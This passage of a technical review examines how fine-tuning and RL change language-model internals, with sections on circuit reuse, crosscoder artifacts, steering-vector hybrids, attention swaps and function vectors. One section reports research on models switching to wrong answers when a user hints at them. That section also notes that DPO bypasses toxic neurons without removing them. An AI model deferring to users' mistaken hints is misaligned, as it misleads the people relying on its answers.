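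The study does not show how the connection developed. The network learned the combined task from scratch, and the researchers did not extract separate circuits for looking up a colour or for reading a function's pattern. The same heads may also perform those simpler tasks, or training may have built the whole chain for the combined task.

### The same heads in different tasks

Rerouting also requires components that can do the same job in more than one setting. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) looked for such components across two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 attention heads. In one task, the model reads that Matthew and Robert had fun at school and Robert gave a ring to someone, and it should name Matthew as the recipient. In the other, it reads a list of three coloured objects and should give the colour of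 one of them.

Of the 32 heads in the two circuits, 25 (78 per cent) belong to both. Two random circuits of the same sizes would share about two heads. Circuits for less similar tasks overlapped much less. For example, only 4 of the 18 components used to choose a year later than a given one also belonged to the colour circuit.

In the name task, a group of heads called inhibition heads makes later heads attend less to Robert. The inhibition heads were also active in the colour task, but they spread their attention over all the colours and gave no useful signal. The model chose the right colour only 49.6 per cent of the time. Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads to attend to the two wrong colours, and did the same with one head that makes whatever it attends to less likely. Accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent without any change to the weights, and the later heads attended less to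 the wrong colours, as they do to Robert in the name task.

This is good evidence that the later part of the circuit works for both tasks once it receives the right signal. But the experimenters could redirect the heads only because they knew which colours were wrong. The model would have to work that out itself, and the experiment does not show that it can. Merullo and colleagues suspect that information about which object the question is about arrives too late for the inhibition heads to use. If so, the obstacle is the order of the layers, as in some two-hop failures, and redirecting attention during training might not remove it.

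A 2024 finding by Nainani and colleagues fits the rerouting account more directly. Variants of the name task reused the original circuit with additional input edges, according to *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026).

Overlap between circuits is harder to interpret in larger models. In GPT-2 Large, the name task and the colour task shared five of the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the answer. In GPT-2 XL they shared none, yet five of the name task's ten heads had the same kind of function in the colour task. A large model may have many heads that can copy a word, and different tasks may use different ones. A combined task could therefore use components that are in neither part's circuit, even if training had created no new mechanism.

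### Whether the parts are the right ones

Comparing a combined circuit with its parts assumes that the network divides the task as a person would. To calculate 6 + 2 × 5, a person recognizes that 2 × 5 comes first and then does the arithmetic. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, extracted separate circuits for these two steps in five language models with up to 8 billion parameters, using one prompt that asked which part to calculate first and another that asked for the answer.

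Kisako and colleagues then tested each circuit on the other task, keeping its edges active and giving all other edges their activations from a corrupted prompt. Neither circuit could fully perform the other's task. If calculating included finding what to calculate first, the calculation circuit should have been able to do both. The researchers suggest that the models may process several terms at once or rely on memorised patterns instead of working through the expression in order.

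They also warn that low overlap does not prove two mechanisms are independent, because a few shared edges can have a large effect on both tasks. Some circuits in their study supported each other's tasks better than the number of shared edges would suggest.

Evidence from arithmetic in words suggests more reuse. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) compares circuits for sums written in digits and in words across 13 models. With each circuit limited to the top 1 per cent of units, the overlap between digits and English words averaged 0.145, against about 0.005 by chance. Models with more overlap were better at the English problems (r = 0.75). Successful models may convert the words into a form that their existing arithmetic components can use, which would be composition by reuse. But low overlap could just as easily result from a model's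 failure as cause it.

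## Features compared between base and reasoning models

Features are directions in a model's activations that represent properties of the text, and comparing them gives more detail than comparing whole heads and layers. A reasoning model with a new mechanism might have features that the base model lacks, while one that only reroutes existing circuits should have the same features as the base model, but active in different places.

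### One code, two decoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a long list. Its encoder computes how active each feature is, and most are at zero. Its decoder stores a direction for each feature and adds up the active ones to rebuild the vector. Separate autoencoders for two models would produce two lists with no obvious way to match them. The crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns one list for both:

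1. The base model and the trained model read the same text, and the crosscoder receives both models' activations for the same token, usually from a middle layer.
2. An encoder turns the two vectors into one shared code, with a number f_j for each feature j.
3. One decoder rebuilds the base model's vector from this code, and another rebuilds the trained model's.

Leaving out constant terms, the two reconstructions are

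h_base ≈ Σ_j f_j d_j^base and h_trained ≈ Σ_j f_j d_j^trained

A feature that helps to rebuild only one model's activations needs a decoder vector for that model alone, so the other vector can shrink to zero. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compare the lengths of the two vectors with the relative decoder norm:

Δ_j = ½ × (1 + (‖d_j^trained‖ − ‖d_j^base‖) / max(‖d_j^trained‖, ‖d_j^base‖))

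They call a feature base-only if Δ is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and new if it is at least 0.9. If the trained model's vector has length 2.0 and the base model's has length 1.9, Δ is ½ × (1 + 0.1/2.0), or 0.525, so the feature is shared. If the base model's vector has length 0.1 instead, Δ is 0.975, so the feature is new.

Δ compares only lengths, so it counts two vectors of equal length as shared even if they point in unrelated directions. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) therefore uses the angle between the vectors to identify shared features that training has redirected. Redirection matters for composition because a later lookup may need the bridge value in a familiar form, as in Zhang and colleagues' two-hop networks.

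### Features that only look new

Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. They found that the original training method for crosscoders makes many features look new when the base model has them too. The cause is a penalty that keeps the code sparse:

μ Σ_j f_j (‖d_j^base‖ + ‖d_j^trained‖)

The penalty can erase a weak feature from one model's decoder, an effect Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature contributes 1.5 units to the trained model's activation and 0.5 to the base model's. With a squared reconstruction error and a penalty of 1 per unit, the best decoder contribution is the true one minus 0.5. The contribution therefore falls to 1.0 for the trained model and to 0 for the base model, and Δ rises from 0.83 to 1. The feature looks entirely new, although the base model has it at a third of the strength.

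The penalty also allows the crosscoder to split one shared feature into two, an artifact called latent decoupling. If both models represent a property with the same vector of length 1, a shared feature adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty whenever it is active. A base-only feature and a new feature with that same vector also add 2 together, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, in which the supposedly base-only feature and the supposedly new one had a cosine similarity of 1.

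To detect both artifacts, they took the trained model's vector for each new feature and calculated the multiple of it that best fit the base model's activations. For a truly new feature, this multiple should be close to zero. They fitted the vector separately to the part of the base activations that the crosscoder reconstructed and the part it missed. A good fit to the missed part indicates shrinkage, and a good fit to the reconstructed part indicates decoupling. Most of the 3,176 features that the original method marked as new failed these tests.

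The corrected method, BatchTopK, removes the penalty on length. It keeps only the strongest activations across a batch of text, with a fixed average number per token, and sets the rest to zero. Most of the features it marked as new passed the tests.

Minder and colleagues then tested whether the new features affect behaviour by adding some of them to the base model's activations and running the result through the chat model's remaining layers. For tokens near the start of an answer, the half of the BatchTopK features with the highest Δ closed 50 per cent of the gap to the chat model's output probabilities, and the other half closed 6 per cent. Under the original method, features with high Δ closed no more of the gap than those with low Δ.

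Over whole answers, the part of the chat model's activations that even the corrected crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the change in behaviour as the part it reconstructed. A model that composes skills in writing has to keep track of its steps throughout an answer, so a short list of new features could omit what matters for composition.

### Features that only look shared

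A crosscoder can also hide new features because it uses one set of active features for both models. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature lowers the reconstruction error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total. When only a few features can be active, it is selected over a feature that lowers the error by 1.0 in the trained model and not at all in the base model. Minder and colleagues also tried selecting the active features separately for each model. This marked more features as new, but most of the extra ones were artifacts of the separate selection.

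Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserve part of the feature list for each model in advance. In their dedicated feature crosscoder, a feature in the trained model's part always has a base decoder vector of zero, which removes any training incentive to make it shared. They tested the design on artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of the two simulated models. It found more of these 102 than an ordinary crosscoder, but usually produced more false positives too.

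Dedicated crosscoders work less well for comparing base and reasoning models. Jiralerspong and Bricken, who mainly compared models from different developers, warn that the method can struggle when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) tests ordinary and dedicated crosscoders on a base model and a version trained with RL to use tools. Replacing the base model's activations with their reconstructions raised its tool-use score by 8.9 percentage points with ordinary crosscoders and 6.1 with dedicated ones. A faithful reconstruction should not give the base model this ability, so the smaller rise suggests that dedicated crosscoders separate the two models' features slightly better, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.12).

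*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), a variant meant for narrow fine-tuning, also changes the text. It includes answers written by both the base model and the fine-tuned one, so that behaviour specific to either is well represented. That approach would suit a study of composition, where the changes may appear only on a small class of problems.

### RL and SFT on the same problems

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct comparison of RL and SFT in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base with RL and another with SFT on the same 47,000 mathematics problems, did the same with Qwen2.5-7B, and compared each trained model with its base. The base and trained models shared most features in every case. SFT added many features found almost only in the trained model and lost many of the base model's, while RL added and lost very few. The pattern also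 held for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and for a crosscoder that covered the base, SFT and RL models together.

This fits the idea that RL mostly reuses what the base model already has, but the comparison has several weaknesses. The crosscoders used the penalty that Minder and colleagues showed can make features falsely appear new. SFT and RL used the same problems, but SFT imitated solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, while RL used the model's own answers. SFT also used a learning rate 50 times as high. Half of the text used to train the crosscoders was reasoning by DeepSeek-R1. That text probably resembles the SFT solutions more than the RL model's answers, so it may have made SFT features easier to find.

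Shi and colleagues also tracked which 50 features were most distinctive at each point in training. Under SFT, many features stayed on the list from early on. Under RL, the lists at neighbouring checkpoints had almost nothing in common until near the end, which they interpret as continuing reorganisation. But the list always contains 50 features, even when hardly any are distinctive, so if RL changed little, most of the list would be noise and would turn over in the same way.

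Shi and colleagues then looked for features behind RL's gains on questions outside mathematics. They selected questions that the RL model got right and the base model got wrong, and kept the features that were more active in the RL model across all five sets of questions. This left 50 features in the smaller model and 16 in the larger one. Setting these features to zero made the RL models fail on 14 to 46 per cent of the questions. Setting them to a high value in the base models led those models to answer 12.5 to 55.6 per cent correctly. Shi and colleagues conclude that the base models already had the necessary circuitry and lacked only a signal to activate it.

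These figures are hard to interpret because the base models began with every question wrong, so any disturbance that changed their answers could only raise the score. PIQA, one of two further tests, has two options per question, so every changed answer is correct. The gains of 28.2 and 32.9 per cent there could come from features that only disturb the model. The gain of 55.6 per cent on SciQ, which has four options, is better evidence because it is well above what random answers would give. A control using random features of the same strength would show how much of the other gains depends on the particular features chosen.

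### Building a hybrid

A different approach is to try to turn the base model into the trained one with a few known parts. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, do this for thinking models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Their hybrid leaves the base model's weights unchanged and adds steering vectors, which are directions that bring about a behaviour when added to a model's activations. (The function vectors used in experiments with frozen weights are a related tool.)

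The researchers first trained a sparse autoencoder with only 5 to 15 features on sentences from each thinking model's reasoning. Each feature served as a category of reasoning step, such as breaking down a problem, performing a calculation or stating the answer.

They next trained one steering vector per category. They ran the thinking model's answers through the base model and found the tokens that the base model would not have produced. The autoencoder used the thinking model's activations to assign each of these positions to a category. Training adjusted the vectors, and a small network that sets their strength, to make the base model predict the thinking model's token at these positions.

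When the hybrid answers a question, both models process the text so far. If they prefer the same next token, the hybrid writes it. If they disagree, the autoencoder picks a category from the thinking model's activations, the hybrid adds the matching vector to the base model's activations, and the base model chooses the token. The score is the share of the gap that the hybrid closes:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (thinking − base)

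The table shows percentage accuracy on MATH500 for six of the nine model pairs. The Open-Reasoner-Zero models were trained with RL alone, and the R1-Distill models with SFT on solutions from DeepSeek-R1.

| Thinking model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Thinking | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | RL | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | RL | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 50% |
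| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| R1-Distill-14B | Distillation | 63.4 | 69.5 | 97.0 | 18% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% |

Over three mathematics benchmarks, recovery averaged about 76 per cent for the four RL models. Venhoff and colleagues report an average of 11 per cent for the distilled models, but their results give that figure only if QwQ-32B is included. The four distilled models alone average 8.5 per cent. For the RL models, the hybrid steered only about 5 to 12 per cent of tokens.

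Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, while distillation also changes the steps. The comparison at 32 billion parameters supports this difference, because the RL and distilled models started from the same base and reached similar scores. The models are less evenly matched at smaller sizes. R1-Distill-1.5B scores 93.4 per cent on MATH500, against 58.6 for the RL model of that size, so its hybrid needed a much larger improvement to match it.

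Low recovery may also reflect a poor set of categories, and the researchers acknowledge that their vectors may not have captured what distillation taught. For R1-Distill-14B, nearly all the steering on MATH500 came from two vectors, one for restating the problem and one for remarks about the reasoning, and these may have captured DeepSeek-R1's style more than its mathematics.

### Whether the vectors supply only timing

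The steering vectors are trained to reproduce the thinking model's own text, so they may supply part of how to carry out a step as well as prompting the base model to take it. Ward and colleagues' rank-1 adapters showed that small trained additions can have large effects. The additions here include the network that sets the steering strength, whose first layer has about 786,000 weights for the 1.5-billion-parameter base model.

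Venhoff and colleagues tested the parts separately on two of the RL models. The full hybrids recovered about 77 per cent of the gap on average over two benchmarks. Recovery fell to between 20 and 28 per cent when the category was random, and below zero when random directions replaced the learned ones. The learned strengths were therefore not enough by themselves, and the result for random directions shows that the content of the vectors matters, not just their timing. The vectors may still only activate existing computations, since a fixed vector cannot contain the answer to a new problem.

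The signal also carries more information than "when" suggests, because the thinking model checks every token and flags each one it would not have written. In the string example, suppose the base model has written "cba" and then starts to double the first letter of "abc". The thinking model flags this, and the hybrid steers. If the base model now copies from "cba", it must have been able to find the right string. But the thinking model detected that the first choice was wrong, possibly using a mechanism that training built. The experiment takes this error detection directly from the trained model, so it cannot show whether the base model had it.

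Some of the recovered gap may reflect differences in the prompts rather than reasoning. The base model received only the question, while the thinking model also received an instruction to reason step by step and a format for the answer. For Open-Reasoner-Zero-0.5B, stating the answer accounted for 28 to 32 per cent of the steered tokens. A base model with the same instruction would have been a useful control. This concern applies to the distilled models too, so it does not explain why they recovered less.

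On MATH500, the hybrid for the largest RL model still scored 14 points below the thinking model. The remaining gap could reflect new mechanisms, or timing too subtle for a dozen categories to capture.

### Old features in new places

None of these studies trained a model to compose two known skills, and finding few new features does not rule out new computation between existing ones. In Wang and colleagues' two-hop network, the second lookup was a new mechanism, but the network could already represent Michelle, "born in" and 1964. A crosscoder might therefore have found only shared features before and after the network learned the lookup.

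Rerouting can be just as hard to detect. A new connection from the reversing components to the doubling components is a relation between features, and the crosscoder lists only the features themselves. At a layer before the connection takes effect, nothing would differ between the models. At a later layer, the crosscoder might find the same features in both models, which would leave the better answers unexplained.

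Rerouting can produce a feature that looks new. Suppose both models have a feature for "cba", but only the trained model activates it at the position where doubling begins. The crosscoder uses the same feature activations to reconstruct both models, so using the shared feature there would wrongly add "cba" to the base model's reconstruction. It can avoid this error by learning a second feature whose decoder vector has the same direction for the trained model but is zero for the base model. The corrected training method would not prevent this, and the second feature would pass the tests for artifacts because the base model's activations lack "cba" at that position. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that crosscoders cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active at different times.

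Researchers could check for this by comparing the direction of each supposedly new feature with every direction the base model uses anywhere in the text. A close match would suggest that training moved an old feature to a new place in the text. They could then trace which attention heads write the feature there, and run the base model with the trained model's attention patterns to see whether the feature appears.

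## Swapping attention patterns and weights between checkpoints

Two checkpoints can have the same components and features but route different information to them. Swapping attention patterns tests directly whether this difference explains a difference in behaviour. Researchers give both checkpoints the same prompt, record the attention patterns in one (the donor), and run the other (the receiver) with those patterns in place of its own. The donor's patterns determine which positions each head reads from, but the receiver's own weights determine what the head copies and how the MLP layers process the result. If training changed only the routing, the receiver should behave like the donor when given its patterns.

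Researchers measure a swap by how much of the performance gap between the two checkpoints it closes, as Venhoff and colleagues did with their hybrids. For example, a model might chain two skills on 20 per cent of problems before training and 80 per cent after. If inserting the trained model's attention patterns into the earlier checkpoint raises its score to 65 per cent, the swap has closed 45 of the 60 points, or 75 per cent of the gap.

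Swapping attention patterns can miss a new mechanism. The donor's patterns depend on everything its lower layers have computed, so a new component in those layers could determine where attention goes, and the receiver would get the resulting patterns without having the component. Copying weights is a stricter test because the receiver then has to compute the patterns itself.

### Heads that follow misleading hints

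Gupta and colleagues used both methods to study misleading hints, not composition. The hints included a user's remark such as "I think the answer is B", a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, and a worked example with the wrong label. Each kind could make a model switch from the right answer to the wrong one.

In three post-trained models, resetting the outputs of the eight most influential heads to their values without the hint reversed 69 to 92 per cent of the switches across the four kinds of hint. Resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8 per cent. In a fourth model, Qwen-2.5-14B, resetting the top eight heads reversed only 44 per cent, so the switches depended on more heads.

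The base models seem to have these heads already. In plain text, the Llama-3.1-8B base model gave in to hints on 75 per cent of matched questions, compared with 58 per cent for its post-trained version. In chat format, it rarely answered correctly until the researchers put eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question. It then began to switch answers when given a hint, and resetting six heads identified in the post-trained model reversed 53 per cent of those switches. The base model's weights had not changed, so the heads could already contribute to this switching before post-training.

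### Copying weights and tuning on 200 examples

The researchers then copied the base model's query and output weights for six of these heads into a version of Llama fine-tuned with SFT. If SFT had built hint-following into those weights, replacing them should have reduced it. The model chose the hinted option on 81 to 82 per cent of the test prompts after the replacement, compared with 80 per cent before.

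Copying from the SFT model into the base model showed that the method can change behaviour. The base model followed hints in chat format on 21 per cent of prompts. This rose to 90 per cent with the SFT model's first 12 layers and to 57 per cent with only the MLP parts of the first two. The copied parts also helped the base model with the format, since its accuracy on questions without hints rose from 3 per cent to 72 per cent with the 12 layers and to 22 per cent with the two MLP parts. SFT may therefore have changed how the model reads a chat prompt, which then brought existing heads into use.

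A fine-tuning experiment supports this explanation. Gupta and colleagues trained adapters for the Llama base model on about 200 general assistant examples, none of which contained a hint. After 50 training steps, the model followed hints on 86 to 94 per cent of the test prompts, at least as often as the SFT model, which was trained on 939,000 examples. Eight heads from Meta's post-trained Llama accounted for 54 to 73 per cent of the switches.

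A study of composition would need a similar control. A model might start to chain skills after training on composed problems only because it has learned the answer format. Training on unrelated examples in that format would test for this.

### The swap in six middle layers

The pattern swap compared later stages of training, using public checkpoints of Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B from after preference training with DPO and after the final RL stage. Across these and larger models, hints raised the probability of the wrong option more after RL than before it in 12 of 13 comparisons. The change was modest, about 7 percentage points in the main test of each of the two smaller models.

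Gupta and colleagues swapped the attention patterns of every head in six layers just below the heads that attend most to the hinted letter. The swap moved 72 per cent of the difference in one direction and 73 per cent in the other in Tulu, and 61 and 62 per cent in OLMo. Correct answers to questions without hints did not change, so the swap had not simply disrupted the models.

The researchers also swapped the queries and keys separately. In OLMo, the donor's queries alone moved 54 to 57 per cent of the difference. In Tulu, the queries moved 46 to 50 per cent and the keys 35 to 45 per cent. The values, which carry the content that heads copy, also moved 33 to 38 per cent in Tulu, so the checkpoints differed in more than routing. Queries, keys and values all depend on the layers below, so these tests do not show which weights RL had changed.

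The researchers also made swaps in random sets of layers to test whether the choice of layers mattered. Two of the random sets in Tulu moved 63 to 74 per cent of the difference, as much as the middle layers did. Both contained layer 17, which holds the head with the most influence on the switched answers. For each model, the researchers then drew 20 new sets that excluded this layer and the others they had linked to hints, and every set moved less than 30 per cent of the difference.

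In Tulu, swapping layer 17 alone moved 64 to 68 per cent, and swapping it together with the middle layers moved 88 to 89 per cent. The separate effects add up to far more than the joint effect, as expected if the middle layers act partly through layer 17. However, the researchers noticed layer 17's role only after seeing the first results, and ran the new controls on the same 57 questions.

They set pass marks for many of their tests in advance and list 13 that the results missed. Eight of these concern the swaps or a related method that multiplies the attention to the hint by a constant.

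| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Swapping the middle layers moves over twice as much as any control set | Failed in Tulu because of layer 17 |
| With new kinds of hint, control swaps move less than 30% | One control in Tulu moved 47% |
| Swapping values alone moves less than 30% | 33% and 38% in Tulu |
| Adding one fixed shift to the queries in each middle layer moves at least 30% | 23% and 24% in OLMo |
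| Scaling attention to the hint in all layers moves at least 60% in all four cases | 51% in one case in Tulu |
| Scaling it in the middle layers achieves at least 60% of the effect of scaling it everywhere | 54% in one case in OLMo |
| Scaling it only in the heads that attend to the hinted letter moves at least 60% | 36% and 37% in OLMo, nothing in Tulu |
| In base models, each increase in the middle layers' attention to the hint strengthens its effect | The effect fell slightly at the last step in OLMo |

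The other five were about strongly worded hints, reasoning before answering, attention to the hinted letter on a published test set, two-turn conversations, and commercial models.

The misses weaken the claim that the effect is confined to six layers, and they count against any explanation based on a few heads. The main result is stronger, because the swap worked in both directions and in two separately trained models. It is good evidence that much of what RL changed acts through attention in the middle of the network, but weaker evidence that RL changed nothing else.

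### Wrappers and bypasses

Earlier work had found that training can change a model's behaviour while leaving an old ability intact, which a pattern swap could miss. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) pretrained small transformers to count how often a letter, almost always "a", occurs in a string. They then fine-tuned the models to count "b" on strings that often or always contained exactly one more "b" than "a", so a model could get the right answer by counting "a" and adding one.

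Models fine-tuned at a low learning rate appeared to keep their pretrained ability to count "a" and add a shortcut that converted the result into an answer for "b". They failed on strings where the shortcut gave the wrong answer, and removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored their ability to count "a". Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper and write the result as g ∘ f, where f is the pretrained ability and g is the wrapper. One of the two composed operations is therefore new. When pretraining had included enough examples of counting "b", the models learned to count it properly.

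They also fine-tuned a transformer whose weights they had compiled from a written program, which made its attention easy to read. After fine-tuning, the model still attended to "a" and its attention patterns had barely changed, so swapping them between the two checkpoints would have had little effect, even though the checkpoints gave different answers. Its attention shifted only with a higher learning rate and training data in which the shortcut did not work.

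Preference training can also change which existing neurons become active. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to reduce GPT-2 medium's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. Training barely changed the MLP vectors that promote toxic words. Small changes spread over many earlier neurons shifted the residual stream so that it activated these vectors less. Multiplying the input weights of seven of these vectors by ten returned the score to 0.458.

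Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypassed the ability to generate toxic text instead of removing it. Their last experiment shows that the toxic vectors still worked. But amplifying them tenfold would probably raise toxicity whatever DPO had done, so the experiment does not prove that reduced activation was the whole explanation. A later study of four models, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), found that a few toxic neurons do not fully explain DPO's effect.

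Composition could develop in the same way. Suppose the doubling neurons don't fire on "cba" because its vector lies just outside the region that activates them. A small shift in the residual stream would be enough to connect the two skills without changing any attention pattern.

### Instructions that select a circuit

A model that composes skills also has to choose the right skill at each step. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) studied how instructions determine this choice in the base, SFT and DPO versions of OLMo-2. They gave the models the same word with different instructions, such as giving an adjective's antonym or its comparative form. They then replaced the instruction with a filler token and inserted the vectors the model had computed at the end of the original instruction. This made the right answer more likely, so the model had stored a usable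 summary of the task before it processed the word. Inserting vectors at two layers together had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of inserting them at each layer separately.

The researchers also traced which attention heads lay on the paths from the instruction to the answer. Different tasks used similar heads in the early layers but different ones in later layers, and the researchers conclude that the stored instruction selects a circuit. They argue that base models already form these vectors, but that the vectors select circuits only after instruction tuning. If so, instruction tuning would be rerouting, because it lets an existing signal control existing components.

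The evidence that tuning is necessary is weak. Inserting the vectors also improved the base model's answers, so the vectors had some effect even before tuning. The path tracing covered only models with 1 billion parameters and followed only the strongest attention links. The main similarity scores compare two settings of the tracing method on the same task, so they do not measure how much the heads differ between tasks. None of the instructions asked for two operations in sequence.

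### A swap test for composition

A matching experiment would need two checkpoints like the RL models that Yuan and colleagues trained from the same starting point, one on single functions and the other on pairs of functions. The single-function model would be the "before" checkpoint.

Both checkpoints would have to read identical text, because attention patterns from texts of different lengths do not line up. For a model that writes out its steps, the text would include the bridge value, and the researchers would measure the model's output after it.

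Reversing and doubling would be poor skills to test, because they only move letters around. Any network with copying heads could copy the last letter twice and read the rest backwards without using its doubling skill. Arithmetic would be safer. In Exoo and colleagues' transformer, an MLP layer does the addition, so a donor checkpoint's attention pattern could supply the numbers but not their sum.

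The researchers would also run each swap on f and g alone. If the receiver can no longer do either, its failure at the composition means little. Swaps in random layers would show whether the choice of layers matters.

If the earlier checkpoint can compose when given the trained model's attention patterns, the trained model cannot compose when given the earlier patterns, and both skills survive the swaps, then the earlier checkpoint lacks only the routing. Copying the trained model's query and key weights into the earlier checkpoint could show where that routing comes from. If the weights also transfer the ability to compose, training probably changed how the heads themselves determine where to attend. If they do not, something in the lower layers may be computing the new patterns, and it could be a new mechanism.

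If the earlier patterns stop the trained model from composing but the trained patterns do not help the earlier checkpoint, the new routing is necessary but not sufficient for composing. Wang and colleagues' two-hop network might show this, because before training its upper layers had no second copy of the facts to look up. If neither swap has an effect and both skills survive, the change is probably in the values or the MLP layers, as with a wrapper or a bypass. The researchers would then have to swap those.

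It is unclear whether anyone has run this test. Gupta and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had swapped attention between successive post-training checkpoints to explain any change in behaviour. The closest result for composition comes from *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026), on looped transformers. The choice between two maps, applied to the state before it enters a block of layers, determines whether the network gives the one-hop or the two-hop answer. When the one-hop run received the two-hop run's attention patterns in the block's second layer, the share of two-hop answers rose from 0.1 to 65.9 per cent. Both runs used the same frozen block, so a change in routing can be enough to switch a network from one hop to two. The result does not show that training produces composition in this way.

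## Composition with the weights frozen

If a model composes two skills while its weights stay fixed, the weights already contain whatever the composition needs. The model lacked only the right internal state, which an experimenter can supply through examples in the prompt, a vector added to the residual stream, or learned vectors used in place of word embeddings.

Added vectors need more care than examples. Suppose a layer multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W and adds a fixed bias b. If the experimenter adds a vector v to the input, the layer computes

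W(h + v) + b = Wh + (b + Wv)

Adding a vector at one position has the same effect there as changing the bias, leaving normalisation aside. The tiny network in the earlier example came to compute exclusive-or when one unit's threshold fell from 2 to 1. Adding 1 to that unit's input would do the same without changing any weights. An added vector can therefore make a frozen network compute something it has never computed before. Examples in a prompt are cleaner evidence, because the network then produces the internal state itself.

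### Extracting a function vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a single vector can make a model perform a task that its prompt doesn't mention. They extracted these vectors from GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, as follows:

1. They gave the model prompts with examples of a task, such as pairs of antonyms, and recorded each attention head's average output at the last token.
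2. They shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average from the first step and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.
3. They repeated this for every head over many tasks and kept the ten heads, out of 448, with the largest average effect.

The function vector for a task t is the sum of those heads' average outputs on that task:

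v_t = Σ_h ā_h(t)

To apply it, the researchers added v_t to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the network. On six simple tasks, accuracy without examples rose from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent for GPT-J and from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. These figures cover only questions that the models could answer when given ten examples. With the English-to-French vector added, GPT-J completed 'The word "daily" means' with 'tous les jours'.

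The vectors had much less effect in late layers. They seem to trigger computation in the layers above them rather than contain the answer. The steering vectors in the hybrid models may also trigger computation in later layers.

### The capital of the last country

Todd and colleagues then tried to build a vector for a composite task out of vectors for simpler ones. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", the first-copy task returns "Italy", first-capital returns "Rome" and last-copy returns "France". The composite task, last-capital, should return "Paris", with "France" as the bridge value. Its vector is

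v(last-capital) = v(first-capital) + v(last-copy) − v(first-copy)

The formula makes sense if each vector has one part that selects an item and another that determines what to do with it. The sum of first-capital and last-copy then contains "first", "capital", "last" and "copy". Subtracting first-copy removes "first" and "copy", which leaves "last" and "capital".

The researchers tested eight composites of this kind in GPT-J. The table gives percentage accuracy with ten examples in the prompt, with a vector extracted from examples of the composite task, and with the sum.

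| Task on the last item | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Sum of vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise first letter | 75 | 76 | 95 |
| Capitalise | 91 | 64 | 76 |
| Capital of country | 32 | 15 | 60 |
| Company that makes a product | 35 | 30 | 41 |
| Plural | 90 | 28 | 29 |
| Past tense | 89 | 18 | 29 |
| Antonym | 25 | 2 | 7 |
| French translation | 45 | 16 | 6 |

The sum gave higher accuracy than ten examples on three tasks, and nearly doubled accuracy on capitals. GPT-J could therefore find the capital of the last country more often than its performance with examples suggested.

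The summed vector produced the past tense of the last verb 29 per cent of the time, but the same frozen model did so 89 per cent of the time when given ten examples. The weights could therefore perform the composition, so the vector's failure to bring it about can't be due to a missing mechanism.

Todd and colleagues suggest that selecting a word and transforming it are separate stages with their own mechanisms, which different parts of the vector can trigger. That would explain why addition works at all, but not why it works for capitals and fails for plurals, since both tasks select a word and then transform it.

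### Why a sum is not a composition

Addition ignores order, so the vector for reversing a string plus the vector for doubling its first letter is the same whichever skill comes first. But "abc" becomes "ccba" if reversing comes first and "cbaa" if doubling does, and one sum cannot produce both answers from the same prompt. A sum also cannot express repetition, because adding a vector to itself only makes it stronger, whereas shifting a string twice is different from shifting it once. If a sum does produce an ordered chain, the order must come from the network, for example because the components for one skill are in earlier layers than those for the other.

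The list tasks don't test this, because both orders of the steps give the same answer. Taking the capital of every country and then choosing the last one gives "Paris", and so does choosing "France" first and then taking its capital.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention*, chose tasks closer to g(f(x)), such as finding a word's antonym and translating it into French. They trained a vector for each skill on ten examples, with the weights of Llama 3 8B frozen, and added the two vectors at the same layer. They also trained a new vector directly on ten examples of the composite. These are the percentages of answers that matched the expected word exactly:

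| Composite task | Sum of two vectors | Vector trained on the composite |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym in French | 32 | 55 |
| Antonym in German | 24 | 55 |
| Synonym in French | 64 | 77 |
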